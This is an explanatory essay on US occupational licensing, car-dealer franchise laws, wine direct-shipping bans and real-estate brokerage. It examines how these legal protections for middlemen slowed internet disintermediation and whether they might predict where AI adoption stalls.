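# Occupational licensing and franchise laws as predictors of where AI deployment stalls

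## How the law protects middlemen, and why that might slow AI

Most goods and services reach the customer through a middleman, such as a shop, an agent, a broker, or a professional like a lawyer or doctor. Economists use the term disintermediation for when producers and customers start to deal with each other directly. The internet caused a good deal of it. For example, travellers who once booked flights through an agent now mostly buy them on a website. Other middlemen were barely displaced, and the law protects many of those. In much of the United States, a car maker may not sell a new car directly to a driver, a pharmacy may not dispense many medicines without a prescriber's signature, and only a lawyer may give legal advice. A protected intermediary is a person or firm whose place between producer and customer depends on a law like these.

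AI systems can now do much of what these middlemen do, such as drafting a lease or comparing offers on a car, but the law often determines whether anyone may sell that work to the public without a licensed person involved. If protective laws explain where the internet's advance stopped, then counting them by industry and state might help predict where AI will stall, meaning where a lasting gap will open between what AI can do and what people allow or trust it to do. A stall isn't necessarily bad, and many people would want one in surgery.

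### Licences, certifications and franchise laws

An occupational licence is the government permission a person needs to do a given job for pay legally. In a state that licenses hairdressing, for example, it is an offence to cut strangers' hair for money without a licence. *License to Work*, from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such rules, mentions fines and even jail for people who work unlicensed. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an occupational licence, which belongs to a person, from a business licence, which belongs to a firm, such as a bar's liquor licence. Getting an occupational licence takes an average of 362 days of education, one state exam and almost $300 in fees, according to R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills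 Pathways* (2026).

A certification protects a title but does not restrict who can do the work. A project manager may hold and advertise one, but it is legal to manage projects without it. US government statisticians define the terms slightly differently, classifying credentials issued by private bodies as certifications and those issued by government agencies as licences. For most jobs, both definitions give the same result.

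Franchise law protects a firm against its own supplier. For car dealerships, state laws limit how manufacturers may treat dealers and often bar manufacturers from selling directly to the public. These restrictions keep a dealership in business, whether or not its salespeople need a licence.

### How common licensing is

About 5% of American workers needed a licence in the 1950s. In 2025, 21.6% of employed people held one and another 2.5% held only a certification, according to the latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Cramer and Nunn (2025) report in *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* that the licensed share has stayed near 22% since 2016. They attribute the long rise before that to states licensing more occupations and to workers moving from farming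 and manufacturing into services, where licences were already common.

Other estimates run from 19% to 29%, mostly because researchers count different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* explains that the bureau's interviewers ask people whether they have an active credential and whether a government issued it, so a computer technician who got a real-estate licence out of interest counts as licensed. Kleiner and Krueger's *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* (2008) used a special Gallup survey to estimate that 29% of workers were required to hold a licence in 2006. Kleiner and Vorotnikov got 19% by pooling two surveys. One of those surveys, conducted online, gave 22% by itself, but its respondents were older, better educated and more likely to work for the government, all of which are associated with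 holding a licence. Carollo and colleagues instead coded the statutes and weighted each licensed occupation by its employment. Their figure is also a little over 20%, but they warn that it measures how many jobs the laws cover and cannot substitute for the number of people who hold licences.

The range is wider abroad. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compared 44 countries and found that 14% of workers are licensed in Denmark and 42.5% in India. Its figures, which are based on workers' own reports, are 28% for the United States and almost 33% for Germany. These estimates also depend heavily on the method used. According to the Archbridge Institute's *Provincial Occupational Licensing Index*, Canada's share is 11% when counting workers whose occupation has the exclusive right to practise, and 25% when Canadians are asked whether they hold a licence.

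Licensing rates in the United States vary widely by occupation. In the 2025 official figures, 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% of people in legal occupations held a licence, compared with 8.9% of office and administrative staff and 6.4% of computer and mathematical workers. Someone forecasting AI adoption from these figures alone would expect software and clerical work to change well before medicine. That may well be right, but licensing need not be the reason, since doctors cannot test a diagnosis the way programmers can test code before it ships.

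### Six kinds of protection

Licence counts combine rules that work quite differently, and they omit some protections. The official survey excludes licences held by businesses, and no survey of workers would capture franchise laws. There are at least six kinds of protection, and one profession may have several.

Entry licensing bars people without a licence from an occupation. Where a state requires licensed electricians, this stops a website from sending unlicensed ones to customers' homes, but not from listing licensed electricians, ranking them and taking a commission. An AI system cannot get a licence itself because lawmakers wrote the conditions for human beings. For low- and middle-income jobs, according to the R Street Institute, these typically include a minimum age of 18 and an 11th-grade education. It is less clear whether a company that sells software to the public is "practising"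 the occupation. If it is not, the licensing requirement does not apply to it.

A reserved act is a task that only a licence holder may perform, however it is carried out. Legal advice is the standard example. A website can generally publish a statute or sell a blank form, but telling a particular tenant how to deal with their landlord can count as legal advice. A chatbot that answers the tenant's question comes much closer to giving legal advice than any form-seller did, because it is built to answer questions about individual situations.

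Where the law requires a sign-off, anybody may prepare the work, but a licensed person must approve it before it counts. A website may take an order for a prescription medicine but may not ship it until a prescriber has signed. An AI system could go through the patient's history, choose the drug and fill in the form, but the form would have no legal effect without that signature. How much this slows the process depends on how long the signer spends on each case. A ten-second signature adds little delay, but an in-person examination would use up most of the time AI saves.

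A ban on direct sales restricts the producer, so it applies no matter how good the software is. Under a strict ban, a car maker may describe its cars online but may not sell them there. An AI agent acting for a buyer could negotiate with every dealer in the state at once, which might sharply reduce dealers' margins, but it could not buy from the factory.

Ownership limits restrict who may own the business that does the work. Most American states, for example, do not let non-lawyers own law firms. A technology company in such a state may sell software to a law firm but may not buy the firm, automate most of its work and keep the profit. The rule does not restrict the use of AI, but it leaves the decision about how far to automate to lawyers whose own work is at stake.

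Some laws cap the number of providers, however well qualified the next applicant is. Many cities long issued a fixed number of taxi permits. An app could help passengers find a permitted cab, but it could not lawfully add cabs, and a driverless taxi under the same rule would need one of the existing permits. Limits on training places can have a similar effect. According to figures by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, quoted on economist Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025 while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%, though there were 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. The US has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.8.

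### The case for licensing and the case against

The main argument for licensing is that customers, such as surgical patients, often cannot judge quality even after they buy. If customers cannot tell trained workers from untrained ones, they will pay only for average quality, and workers will have too little reason to train. A licence sets a minimum standard. Supporters add that licensing helps people whom employers might otherwise underrate. Cox, testifying in favour of licensing before the Wisconsin legislature, put the average wage gain from a licence in engineering, architecture, accountancy and related professions at 8.1% for minority workers and 6.1% for women.

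Critics answer that people already in an occupation gain from keeping others out, and that safety rules give them a respectable way to do it. Concern for safety and self-interest can both motivate the same law. Taylor describes a coalition of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after the moralists and smugglers who both benefited, in different ways, from limits on alcohol.

Janna Johnson reviews the research in *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2026), published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. In her summary, which Taylor (2026) reprinted in *Winter 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, she says that licensing now covers over a fifth of the US workforce, raises prices, and in at least some cases has costs that exceed its benefits. Licence holders earn more because of it, so they push for stricter rules and resist looser ones. But she cautions that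 poor data and the variety of licensing rules limit what reformers can learn from the research. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, goes further and denies that the evidence supports the claim that licensing keeps out bad providers. He also cites Hartley and Kleiner's finding that heavily licensed countries tend to be poorer and worse governed. Hartley and Kleiner themselves say that this does not establish cause, and that poor countries with weak institutions may simply adopt more licences.

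*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) is the most careful attempt to measure the costs and benefits of licensing. It relies on the fact that states license different occupations. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. Kleiner and Soltas measured how wages, hours and employment differ where the share of workers with a licence is unusually high for both the occupation and the state. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages in the occupation by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut employment by 29%.

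Estimating the effect on welfare required a model that treats a licence as a delay. A worker who must train for τ years before starting loses ρτ from the logarithmic value of the career, where ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. Pay rises to compensate. If it rose enough, workers would be as keen to enter as before, so a fall in employment means the licence has left workers worse off on balance. Total spending on the occupation similarly indicates whether customers are better or worse off, because those who value the better training will keep buying at the higher price.

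On these measures, licensing reduced the occupation's surplus, the total value that workers and customers get from the trade, by about 12%. Workers bore about 70% of the loss and consumers 30%. For every $10 that licensing added to the price, customers valued the service about $8 more. This counts against Miron's claim, since it suggests that licences buy some real quality, or at least quality that customers believe in. Workers recovered only about 60% of the cost of the required training through higher pay.

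The 12% applies to occupations that some states license and others don't. It doesn't directly measure the effect of licensing doctors and lawyers, because no state leaves them unlicensed for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas did extrapolate to such occupations, and estimated that licensing raised what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make it a net benefit. That extrapolation should carry less weight than the main result. Still, much of the argument over AI concerns medicine and law, and anyone who quotes the 12% against licensing in those fields is using it where Kleiner and Soltas said it doesn't apply. Their model also leaves out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by under a badly built scaffold. Counting such harm would strengthen the case for licensing.

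### A ban that runs one way

Licensing restricts substitution between workers in only one direction, which matters for AI. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes unlicensed workers as illegal substitutes for licensed ones. A laid-off nurse can wait tables, for example, but a laid-off waiter can't legally work as a nurse. The paper compares states with different licensing laws before and after two downturns, and finds that a licence shielded workers from a rise in unemployment of 0.82 percentage points in the Covid recession and 1.11 points in the Great Recession.

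A lawyer may use an AI system as a tool to research and draft, just as they may use a paralegal or a search engine, so long as the lawyer keeps the decision and the liability. The rule reserving legal advice to lawyers forbids delegation, in which the AI system advises the client itself and no lawyer approves each case. The law therefore blocks AI as a rival to licence holders but lets them use it as an assistant. It may even make AI more valuable to them, since clients cannot get its advice without going through them. But if licensing raises pay by something like 15%, it also raises the reward for finding a lawful way to do without the licence holder.

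### The argument in steps

The claim that protective laws predict where AI will stall rests on three premises.

1. Legal protections slowed earlier digital disintermediation, over and above other causes.
2. The same rules bind AI.
3. Researchers can measure protection across sectors and places.

Conclusion: the density of protection predicts the pace and the shape of AI adoption.

Protection density means how many workers, tasks or transactions in a sector or jurisdiction fall under laws that protect middlemen, and how strict those laws are. Pace is how quickly people come to use AI for the work it could do. It has to be judged against a sector's AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, because a sector such as roofing has not stalled if AI cannot yet do much of its work. Shape is how the use divides between tool use and delegation.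 Two sectors could take up AI at the same pace, but customers in one might deal directly with the system while customers in the other still go through a professional who uses it.

It is hard to show that legal protection helped middlemen survive the internet, separately from other causes. Carollo and colleagues found that states are more likely to license work that is more complex, involves more face-to-face contact and can hurt customers more when done badly. Customers might not trust a website with such work regardless of the law, so a protected middleman who survived the internet might have survived without protection. Finding out requires comparing protected middlemen with unprotected ones who do similar work.

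Laws that protect middlemen hardly ever go away. Cramer and Nunn calculate that an occupation licensed by a state in any year from 1950 to 2020 was still licensed the next year 99.9% of the time. AI therefore faces more or less the same statutes that the internet did, but it is less certain that they will constrain AI in the same way. A rule against unlicensed people giving advice may or may not cover a company whose software gives it, and courts and legislatures can settle that either way.

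The share of workers with a licence is the easiest measure to get, but it is rough. Kleiner and Vorotnikov's state estimates run from 14.4% in Georgia to 26.6% in Nevada, with an average margin of error of 3.4 points. Of their 51 jurisdictions, 39 fall within five points of one another, and most of those cannot be told apart. The share also doesn't distinguish laws that reserve a task for licensed workers from laws that require only their signature, and that difference may matter most for AI. A sector where every document needs a quick professional signature could adopt AI as fast as any other without ever handing over the decision.

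## Bans on selling direct: car dealers and wine wholesalers

Americans can buy a phone directly from Apple, but in most states the law requires them to buy a new Ford through a dealer. In *Dormant No More*, Lau identifies only four other consumer goods under a similar restriction: alcohol, tobacco, guns and prescription drugs, though Eli Lilly now sells some medicines directly to patients. If legal protection has saved any middleman from the internet, it should have saved car dealers. About 17,000 franchised dealerships were still trading in 2024, according to *The Middleman Tax on Car Buyers*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which wants the laws repealed.

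### What the dealer laws do

A dealership is usually an independent business with a contract, called a franchise agreement, to sell a particular make of car. It buys cars from the manufacturer, resells them at whatever price it can get, and does warranty repairs at the manufacturer's expense. State laws restrict how the manufacturer may treat the dealership. Lafontaine and Scott Morton (2010), in *Web Appendix for State Franchise Laws, Dealer Terminations, and the Auto Crisis*, sorted those restrictions into four types and checked every state for each type.

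Licensing is the restriction that blocks newcomers. Selling new cars requires a state licence, which states often give only to businesses that already have a franchise. In Hawaii, for example, the state could revoke the licence of anyone who sold new cars without a franchise from the maker. Manufacturers need a licence too, which gives the state an easy way to punish them.

Territory rules stop a manufacturer from opening a second dealership for the same make near an existing one, or at least let the existing dealer contest it. Rules against forcing stop manufacturers from making dealers take cars or accessories they did not order. Termination rules limit a manufacturer's power to drop a dealer. A manufacturer that ended a franchise in Hawaii without good faith could owe the dealer the market value of the whole business, including goodwill.

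In 1979, 54% of states protected car dealers' territories and 74% banned manufacturers from forcing cars on dealers. By 2009 the figures were 94% and 96%, and every state licensed the trade and restricted manufacturers' ability to terminate dealers. These protections spread over the same three decades in which the web emerged, but figures from only two years can't show whether dealers were reacting to it.

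The rules on territory, forcing and termination would not by themselves stop Ford from selling cars on its own website. A licensing rule like Hawaii's might, because it requires the seller to have a franchise. Most states also bar manufacturers from owning a dealership or selling to the public. Rules on what manufacturers pay dealers for warranty work are still in dispute. *4 Automakers Say Their Own Dealers Are Overcharging Them For Repairs* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and FCA (the former Fiat Chrysler) sued in December 2026 to block a New Jersey law on these payments.

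### Why states passed them, and how dealers defend them

Early car makers sold through factory shops, travelling salesmen and department stores as well as dealers. They settled on franchising because dealers paid for the showrooms and the manufacturer could book a sale as soon as a car left the factory. Bodisch (2009), an economist at the US Justice Department writing in his own name, notes in *Economic Effects of State Bans on Direct Manufacturer Sales to Car Buyers* that manufacturers were already granting exclusive territories by contract before any law required them to.

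In the recession of 1920, Ford kept its factories running by making thousands of dealers buy cars they had little hope of selling soon, and Ford and General Motors (GM) did the same in the Depression. Dealers who had put their savings into a Ford showroom could hardly refuse, since Ford could end the franchise without giving a reason. Dealers complained to state legislatures, which began passing franchise laws in 1937. By the 1950s three companies made about 90% of the cars Americans bought, so a dealer who fell out with one of them had few other suppliers.

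Dealers still defend the laws on this ground. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) points out that federal antitrust law forbids dealers to bargain as a group, so each must negotiate alone with a multinational company. It argues that state law restores some of the balance. A writer in Dealers Choice, a trade magazine for dealers, adds that manufacturers take a full part in the lobbying but have not persuaded legislators.

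Crane (2016) replies in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and Politics* that stronger competition among car makers has eroded whatever power they once had to impose harsh terms. The three Detroit companies' market share is now about 40%. Bodisch adds that a manufacturer with a reputation for cheating its dealers would struggle to recruit new ones. Dealers also worry about free-riding, where a customer test-drives a car at the dealership and then orders it for less from the factory. Bodisch suggests that the manufacturer could pay the local dealer a commission on each such sale, and would want to because it needs the test drives.

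I think the dealers' argument is good for some of the rules and poor for others.

  

The need to protect businesses that have invested in a manufacturer's brand justifies the rules on forcing and termination. It is a much weaker reason to ban direct sales by a company that has never had dealers.

The number of franchised dealerships fell despite these laws, from about 20,700 in 2008 to just under 17,000 in 2024. A dealer facing closure can protest to a state board, but these protests often end in a settlement worth less than the dealer's loss, according to another Dealers Choice article. But the biggest cut came through a federal court. GM and Chrysler got the court's permission during their 2009 bankruptcies to end about 2,000 dealer contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry Restructuring and Dealership Terminations*. Congress then gave the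 dealers a right to arbitration. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, counted 1,575 applicants. Arbitrators let the manufacturers close 111 dealerships and ruled for the dealer in 55 cases. The other cases were settled or withdrawn.

### The web sent dealers customers

Before the web, car buyers learned prices mostly by visiting dealerships. Sites such as Edmunds then published prices online. Referral services such as Autobytel gave buyers price information on the car they wanted and referred them to an affiliated dealer, who made the sale.

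Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso studied the effect on prices in California. In Bodisch's summary, Autobytel's customers paid on average $450, or about 2%, less than people who bought offline. Roughly a quarter of the saving came from buying at a cheaper dealer, and the rest from the service's bargaining for the customer, better information and lower costs. Some of the gap may reflect the sort of people who shopped online in those years, since buyers chose whether to use the service, but either way the dealer still made the sale at a lower margin.

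Some firms tried to sell cars themselves instead of referring buyers to dealers. The Consumer Federation of America reports that Texas made it illegal for the online seller CarOrder.com to sell in its home state, and that dealers elsewhere pressed for stricter rules and tougher enforcement as the web grew. Singleton, in *Will the Net Turn Car Dealers into Dinosaurs?*, found that in many states the franchise laws in effect let only licensed dealers sell cars over the internet. This is fairly direct evidence that protection slowed disintermediation, because firms wanted to sell directly and the law prohibited it.

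Manufacturers with dealers have since moved the order online but kept the dealer in the transaction. GM took orders for its electric Hummer through its own website, agreed the price with the customer, and paid the dealer a fixed profit. Volvo offered cars by monthly subscription, but dealers complained, and a California state investigation concluded that Volvo was competing with its own dealers. Volvo brought the scheme back in 2023 with the dealers included. For years Amazon has also considered selling cars on its site, but a marketplace has no franchise, so it needs a dealer behind each new-car listing.

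The bans are not the only reason people still buy cars through dealers. Most buyers want to sit in a car before spending $50,000 on it, and many have an old one to trade in. Bodisch, who wanted the bans repealed, still expected dealers to survive in some form. The electric-car start-up Fisker tried selling direct, which many states allowed it to do, but concluded that paying dealers a margin would cost less than running its own shops.

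### What the ban costs buyers

Lafontaine and Scott Morton conclude from the available evidence and theory in *State Franchise Laws, Dealer Terminations, and the Auto Crisis* (2010) that the laws raise both distribution costs and retail prices. Dealers can cite the Phoenix Center, a think tank, which argued that the laws lower prices by stimulating competition, as reported in Auto Dealer Today's *State Franchise Laws Benefit Consumers, Economic Analysis Concludes* (2016). That argument is hard to reconcile with the territory rules, which keep a second dealer of the same make out of the neighbourhood. The Mercatus Center notes that manufacturers sometimes choose to grant exclusive territories to encourage dealers to invest, but that a compulsory territory removes the threat of a rival if the dealer overcharges.

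The figure people quote most often comes from a Goldman Sachs analyst's report of 2000, by way of Bodisch. It put the saving from building cars to order and selling them direct at $2,225 on a $26,000 car, or 8.6%. The components were:

| Source of saving | Per car |
|---|---|
| Better matching of cars built to cars wanted | $832 |
| Lower inventory | $575 |
| Fewer dealerships | $387 |
| Lower sales commissions | $381 |
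| Lower shipping costs | $50 |

ICLE applied the same percentages to a $50,000 car, adjusted some of them with newer data, and estimated savings of $3,934 to $4,992. It calls the lower number a conservative floor, but that number includes $745 saved on buildings, and one of ICLE's own calculations puts that saving as low as $512. More importantly, the largest saving comes from building cars to order, which manufacturers can partly do through dealers, as GM did with the Hummer. The figures also estimate costs that might disappear, and manufacturers could keep some of that money instead of lowering prices.

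Something closer to a real example comes from Brazil, where from 2000 customers could order GM's small Chevrolet Celta online. They chose from 20 combinations of colours and accessories and paid about 6% less than through the usual channels. ICLE cites the Celta as proof that the savings are real. But Bodisch explains that GM charged less because it was passing on part of a tax benefit, and buyers still collected the car from one of 470 dealers.

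Selling direct has costs of its own. Tesla spent $2,651 per car on selling and administration in 2023, 72% more than Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and leaves much of the retail cost to its dealers. ICLE subtracts Tesla's whole figure from an estimated gross saving of $4,687, which leaves about $2,036 a car. The ban therefore probably costs buyers something, but nobody has measured how much by studying a state repeal.

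### Tesla's route through the states

Tesla began selling its own cars in 2012 and had no dealers, which became its best legal argument in several states. Arizona's law barred a manufacturer from competing with "its dealers", and a court there agreed that a company without dealers could not break it. Delaware's supreme court reached a similar result in 2023. In Massachusetts, the dealers' association lost because the law protected dealers from their own manufacturers, so the association had no standing to sue Tesla.

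Dealers could try to change a law if its wording helped Tesla. Michigan's law had required a manufacturer to sell through "its franchised dealers". In 2014 a state senator whose wife lobbied for auto dealers added a late amendment that deleted the word "its". The legislature passed the bill the next day without debate, and many who voted for it later said they had not known what the deletion was for. Under a 2020 settlement, Tesla may service cars in Michigan and deliver them to customers there, as long as legal title changes hands in another state. In Texas, where Tesla builds cars, a car for a Texan buyer had to leave the state before Tesla could sell it to them.

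Elsewhere Tesla negotiated an exemption for itself. New Jersey gave it two dealer licences, banned its sales in 2014, and allowed them again the next year at up to four locations. In Nevada the dealers' association accepted an exemption after Tesla announced a $5 billion factory. Legislators tied these exemptions to dates, such as having held a licence by 1 January 2014, so that only Tesla qualified. Rivian, a later electric-car maker, is building a $5 billion plant in Georgia with $1.5 billion in state incentives, but a bill to let it sell direct to Georgians died in 2022.

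Lau's survey of all fifty states gives the following picture.

| Who may sell direct | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any manufacturer | 5 | Alaska, Idaho, Illinois |
| Manufacturers with no competing dealers | 12 | California, Florida, Massachusetts |
| Makers of electric cars only, with conditions | 4 | Colorado, Utah |
| Tesla alone, or nobody | 29 | New Jersey, Ohio, Louisiana |

Washington has since left the bottom row, as Rivian and Lucid won the right to sell direct there in 2026. That leaves 28 states closed to every newcomer. Far fewer states are open to Ford or GM, at most five, and Hawaii's inclusion looks doubtful given the licensing clause that Lafontaine and Scott Morton reprinted in 2010.

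Legislators have reasons to side with dealers. Lafontaine and Scott Morton note that states get about 20% of their sales tax revenue through car dealers, who are also well known locally and give generously to campaigns. The National Automobile Dealers Association spent a record $7 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

The bans have not kept electric cars off the road. Rivian told Georgia's legislators in 2022 that two-thirds of American electric-car sales were direct. Buyers in states with bans order online, and the company processes the sale in another state (Illinois, for Rivian) and ships the car. This adds transport costs and waiting time. It may well lose some sales too, but the two-thirds figure doesn't measure that loss because it leaves out people who gave up on buying.

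### Scout, and manufacturers that already have dealers

Volkswagen is now testing whether a company with dealers can get the same treatment as one without. It backs Scout, a revived American brand of off-road vehicles, which plans to sell only directly to customers. The California New Car Dealers Association sued, and in October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Lee (2026) in *Scout Hasn't Sold a Car Yet*. The refusal means only that the suit goes ahead. Dealers in Washington state are also suing, according to Kalmowitz (2026) in *Ram's Solid 2026 Could Break Stellantis' Seven-Year Self-Inflicted Bad Luck Streak*.

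The outcome may depend on small differences in the wording of state laws. California bars a manufacturer from competing with dealers who sell the same make in the same area, and no dealer sells Scouts. Florida's law is broader and covers a manufacturer that has sold any make through independent dealers. If the courts treat Scout and Volkswagen as one manufacturer, Scout could be legal in California and illegal in Florida. If the dealers win in both states, established car makers will be unable to sell direct in most of the country, even by starting a new brand, while Tesla continues to do so.

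### What a car maker's AI sales agent could do

When New Jersey shut down Tesla's sales in 2014, Tesla kept its shops open as galleries, where staff could show the car but not discuss its price or complete a sale. A company chatbot in those galleries would presumably have been barred from quoting prices too. Under a strict ban, a manufacturer's AI agent could explain the car, help the customer choose options and book a test drive, but it would have to refer the customer to a dealer for the sale.

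Even the earlier steps are open to argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, has asked a federal court to strike down two Washington licensing rules, one of which widened the definition of "soliciting", according to Law360's *Automaker Group Wants Wash. Biz Licensing Regs Shut Down*. The dispute is not about AI, but a broad definition of soliciting could matter a great deal for software that starts conversations with possible buyers.

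A dealer could run the same software on its own website much more easily, because it already has the licence and the franchise. The likely obstacle is salesperson licensing. The 2010 text of Hawaii's law required anyone who negotiated car sales to have a licence, and it is unclear whether that covers a dealership's negotiating software, which could never get one. The law also forbade dealers to pay "consumer consultants", which might apply to an AI shopping service funded by commissions from dealers.

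Franchise law therefore gives dealers little reason to adopt AI slowly. It affects who gets to use AI on customers, and it keeps the manufacturer's AI out of the part of the transaction where the dealer makes money.

### Wine: the cleaner test

It is hard to say what car dealers would have lost without their laws, because a car needs test drives, servicing and often a trade-in. Wine is a simpler case, since a bottle is the same wherever the customer buys it. Wine also had a protected middleman. After Prohibition ended, the 21st Amendment gave states special authority over alcohol, and they set up the three-tier system, in which wineries sell to wholesalers, wholesalers to shops, and shops to the public. When wineries started taking orders online, wholesalers and other established firms lobbied for bans on shipping to customers' homes, and seven states made such shipping a felony.

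Supporters of the bans mainly argued that teenagers would order wine online. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, looked into this after a 2002 workshop on barriers to online trade. Ohlhausen, who ran the agency's policy planning office at the time, summarises the findings in *Competition Advocacy*. Officials in states that allowed shipping reported few or no problems with minors, and fewer than with ordinary shops. Some states required an adult's signature on delivery. Most states that collected tax from out-of-state sellers also reported little trouble doing so.

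The staff also compared prices in McLean, Virginia, while Virginia still banned shipments from other states. They sampled wines from a magazine's list of the 50 top wines in America and looked for each one online and in shops within ten miles. Local shops did not stock 15% of the wines available online. With the cheapest shipping, buying online would have saved an average of 8–13% on bottles over $20 and 20–21% on bottles over $40. Cheaper wine could cost less in a local shop, since shipping costs about the same for a $9 bottle as for a $90 one, so shops would have kept much of the everyday trade even without the ban.

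After Virginia legalised direct shipping, Wiseman and Ellig compared prices again and found that the gap between online and local prices had narrowed. This would be expected if the ban had been protecting local sellers from competition. It is better evidence than any available for cars, because the law changed while the product stayed the same. But the comparison covers only one town, and something else could have changed prices there in the meantime.

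The Supreme Court took up the bans in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005) after two appeals courts had disagreed. One had struck down Michigan's rules for favouring the state's own wineries, and the other had upheld New York's, which required an out-of-state winery to set up a physical presence in the state. The Supreme Court ruled against both states, 5–4. A state could still ban direct shipping altogether, but it could not let its own wineries ship while forbidding out-of-state wineries to do so.

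Car makers have not had the same success in federal court. A ban on direct car sales applies to every manufacturer, wherever it is based, so on paper it does not discriminate against other states. A federal appeals court upheld Texas's ban in 2001, and no court has yet held that a dealer law violates the US Constitution. Lau argues that a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork gives challengers a new argument, because a majority of the justices seemed willing to weigh a state law's burden on national trade against its local benefits. Michigan lost its wine rule in court in 2005, but in 2014 it tightened its car rule by deleting one word.

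## Real-estate agents: an easy licence and a shared database

Car makers and wineries kept using middlemen partly because the law barred them from selling directly to customers. No American law bars homeowners from advertising and selling their own homes. Real-estate agents sell or find homes for other people for a commission, usually a percentage of the price. Every state requires them to have a licence, but it is easy to get. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, call the requirements in Massachusetts modest.

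Real-estate licences are easy to get, yet agents survived the internet, which suggests that legal protection was not what saved middlemen. Agents did lose much of their control over information. The share of recent buyers who first found their home online rose from 2% in 1997 to 24% in 2006, according to the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (2007). But agents still took part in 88% of home sales in 2014. *How Rebate Bans, Discriminatory MLS Listing Policies, and Minimum Service Requirements* (Magura, 2007) reports that the inflation-adjusted commission on a sale rose from $10,012 in 1998 to $13,261 in 2006, because agents kept charging about the same percentage as house prices rose.

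Because the licence is easy to get, more people become agents when house prices rise and each sale pays more. The number of agents per sale grew by 47% over the same years. The FTC and Justice Department describe research by Hsieh and Moretti, who found that cities with expensive houses had more agents, each making fewer sales and earning no more than agents elsewhere. They estimated the waste from this excess entry at between $1.1 billion and $8.2 billion in 1990. Since the licence lets in so many people, it can't be what kept agents' prices high.

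### The database and the buyer's agent

Brokers, the licensed people or firms that supervise agents, list the homes they are selling in a shared local database called a multiple listing service. Only brokers and their agents have direct access to it, and they usually write its rules.

A seller's contract with a listing agent sets the commission, which around Boston was normally 5%, and the share that goes to the agent who brings a buyer, usually half. On a $500,000 house, the seller would pay $25,000 and the firm on each side would get $12,500. Under the rules in force until 2024, the listing agent posted the buyer's agent's share in the database as an offer. In the years that Barwick and colleagues studied, agents could see these offers but buyers could not. A buyer's agent therefore knew how much commission each house would bring before showing any of them.

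Steering means showing buyers fewer of the homes with lower commissions. Agents don't have to conspire to do this, since each one earns more by steering. They may steer buyers away from a discount firm's listings even if the firm cuts only its own half of the commission. Magura gives the example of two identical houses that both offer the buyer's agent 3%, where one seller pays 6% in total and the other 4.5%. Most agents also list homes, and an agent who sells the 4.5% house just as readily will find it harder to persuade the next seller to pay 6%. Large firms have more future listings to lose, so they have more reason to steer.

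Discount brokers have complained of this for decades. In a 1979 FTC survey of brokers with cheaper or unusual services, 84% of those with access to a listing database said other brokers had refused to show their homes. They sold 62% of their listings, compared with 88% for all brokers. These brokers had a grievance against the rivals they were describing, and their listings may have differed in other ways. The owner of one discount franchise told the agencies he had met no discrimination.

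### Low-commission listings in Boston

Barwick and colleagues tested for steering using data on 653,475 homes listed in eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. About 59% of listings offered the buyer's agent 2.5%, and another 31% offered 2%. The researchers compared listings that offered less than 2.5% with the rest.

The study found that a low-commission home was 5 percentage points less likely to sell, where the average chance was 65%. If it did sell, it took 12% longer, and the price was about the same. These estimates control for the neighbourhood, the year, 148 features of the property, and the quality of the agent and the firm. The study also compared the same house listed at different times with different commissions, and used a high asking price as a sign of a seller willing to wait.

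Another check compared homes listed by the same agent in the same year, where the listing side stood to earn almost the same amount from each home but the buyer's agent did not. The homes offering the buyer's agent less still sold less often, so a lack of effort by the listing agent is unlikely to explain the gap. Unmeasured differences between sellers could still explain part of it. The evidence comes from a single region. The researchers could see only the buyer's agent's share, so they could not test Magura's case of two houses with equal shares and different totals.

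Steering also appears to have kept low-commission firms small. New firms that started with high commissions were 17% more likely than those that started with low ones to be in the top quarter by revenue at the end of the period. Larger firms bought a smaller fraction of low-commission homes for their clients, and Barwick and colleagues calculate that this reluctance could explain about 40% of the damage to those listings.

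Sellers' habits did little to help firms that charged less. National surveys published in 2013 and 2014 found that 70% of sellers contacted only one agent, and that only 3% chose an agent mainly because of the commission.

### Selling without an agent in Madison

Homeowners in Madison, Wisconsin, could bypass agents and the listing database by advertising on a local website, FSBOMadison.com ("for sale by owner"), for a flat fee of about $150. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2009), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, compared sales through the site with sales through agents and the database from 1998 to 2004.

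The study found no good evidence that using an agent got sellers a significantly higher price. Owners on the website did not pay a listing agent's commission, so they would often have come out thousands of dollars ahead. Homes in the agents' database did sell sooner. Sellers chose where to list, so the price result depends on how well the study accounted for shrewder or more patient owners preferring the cheap site.

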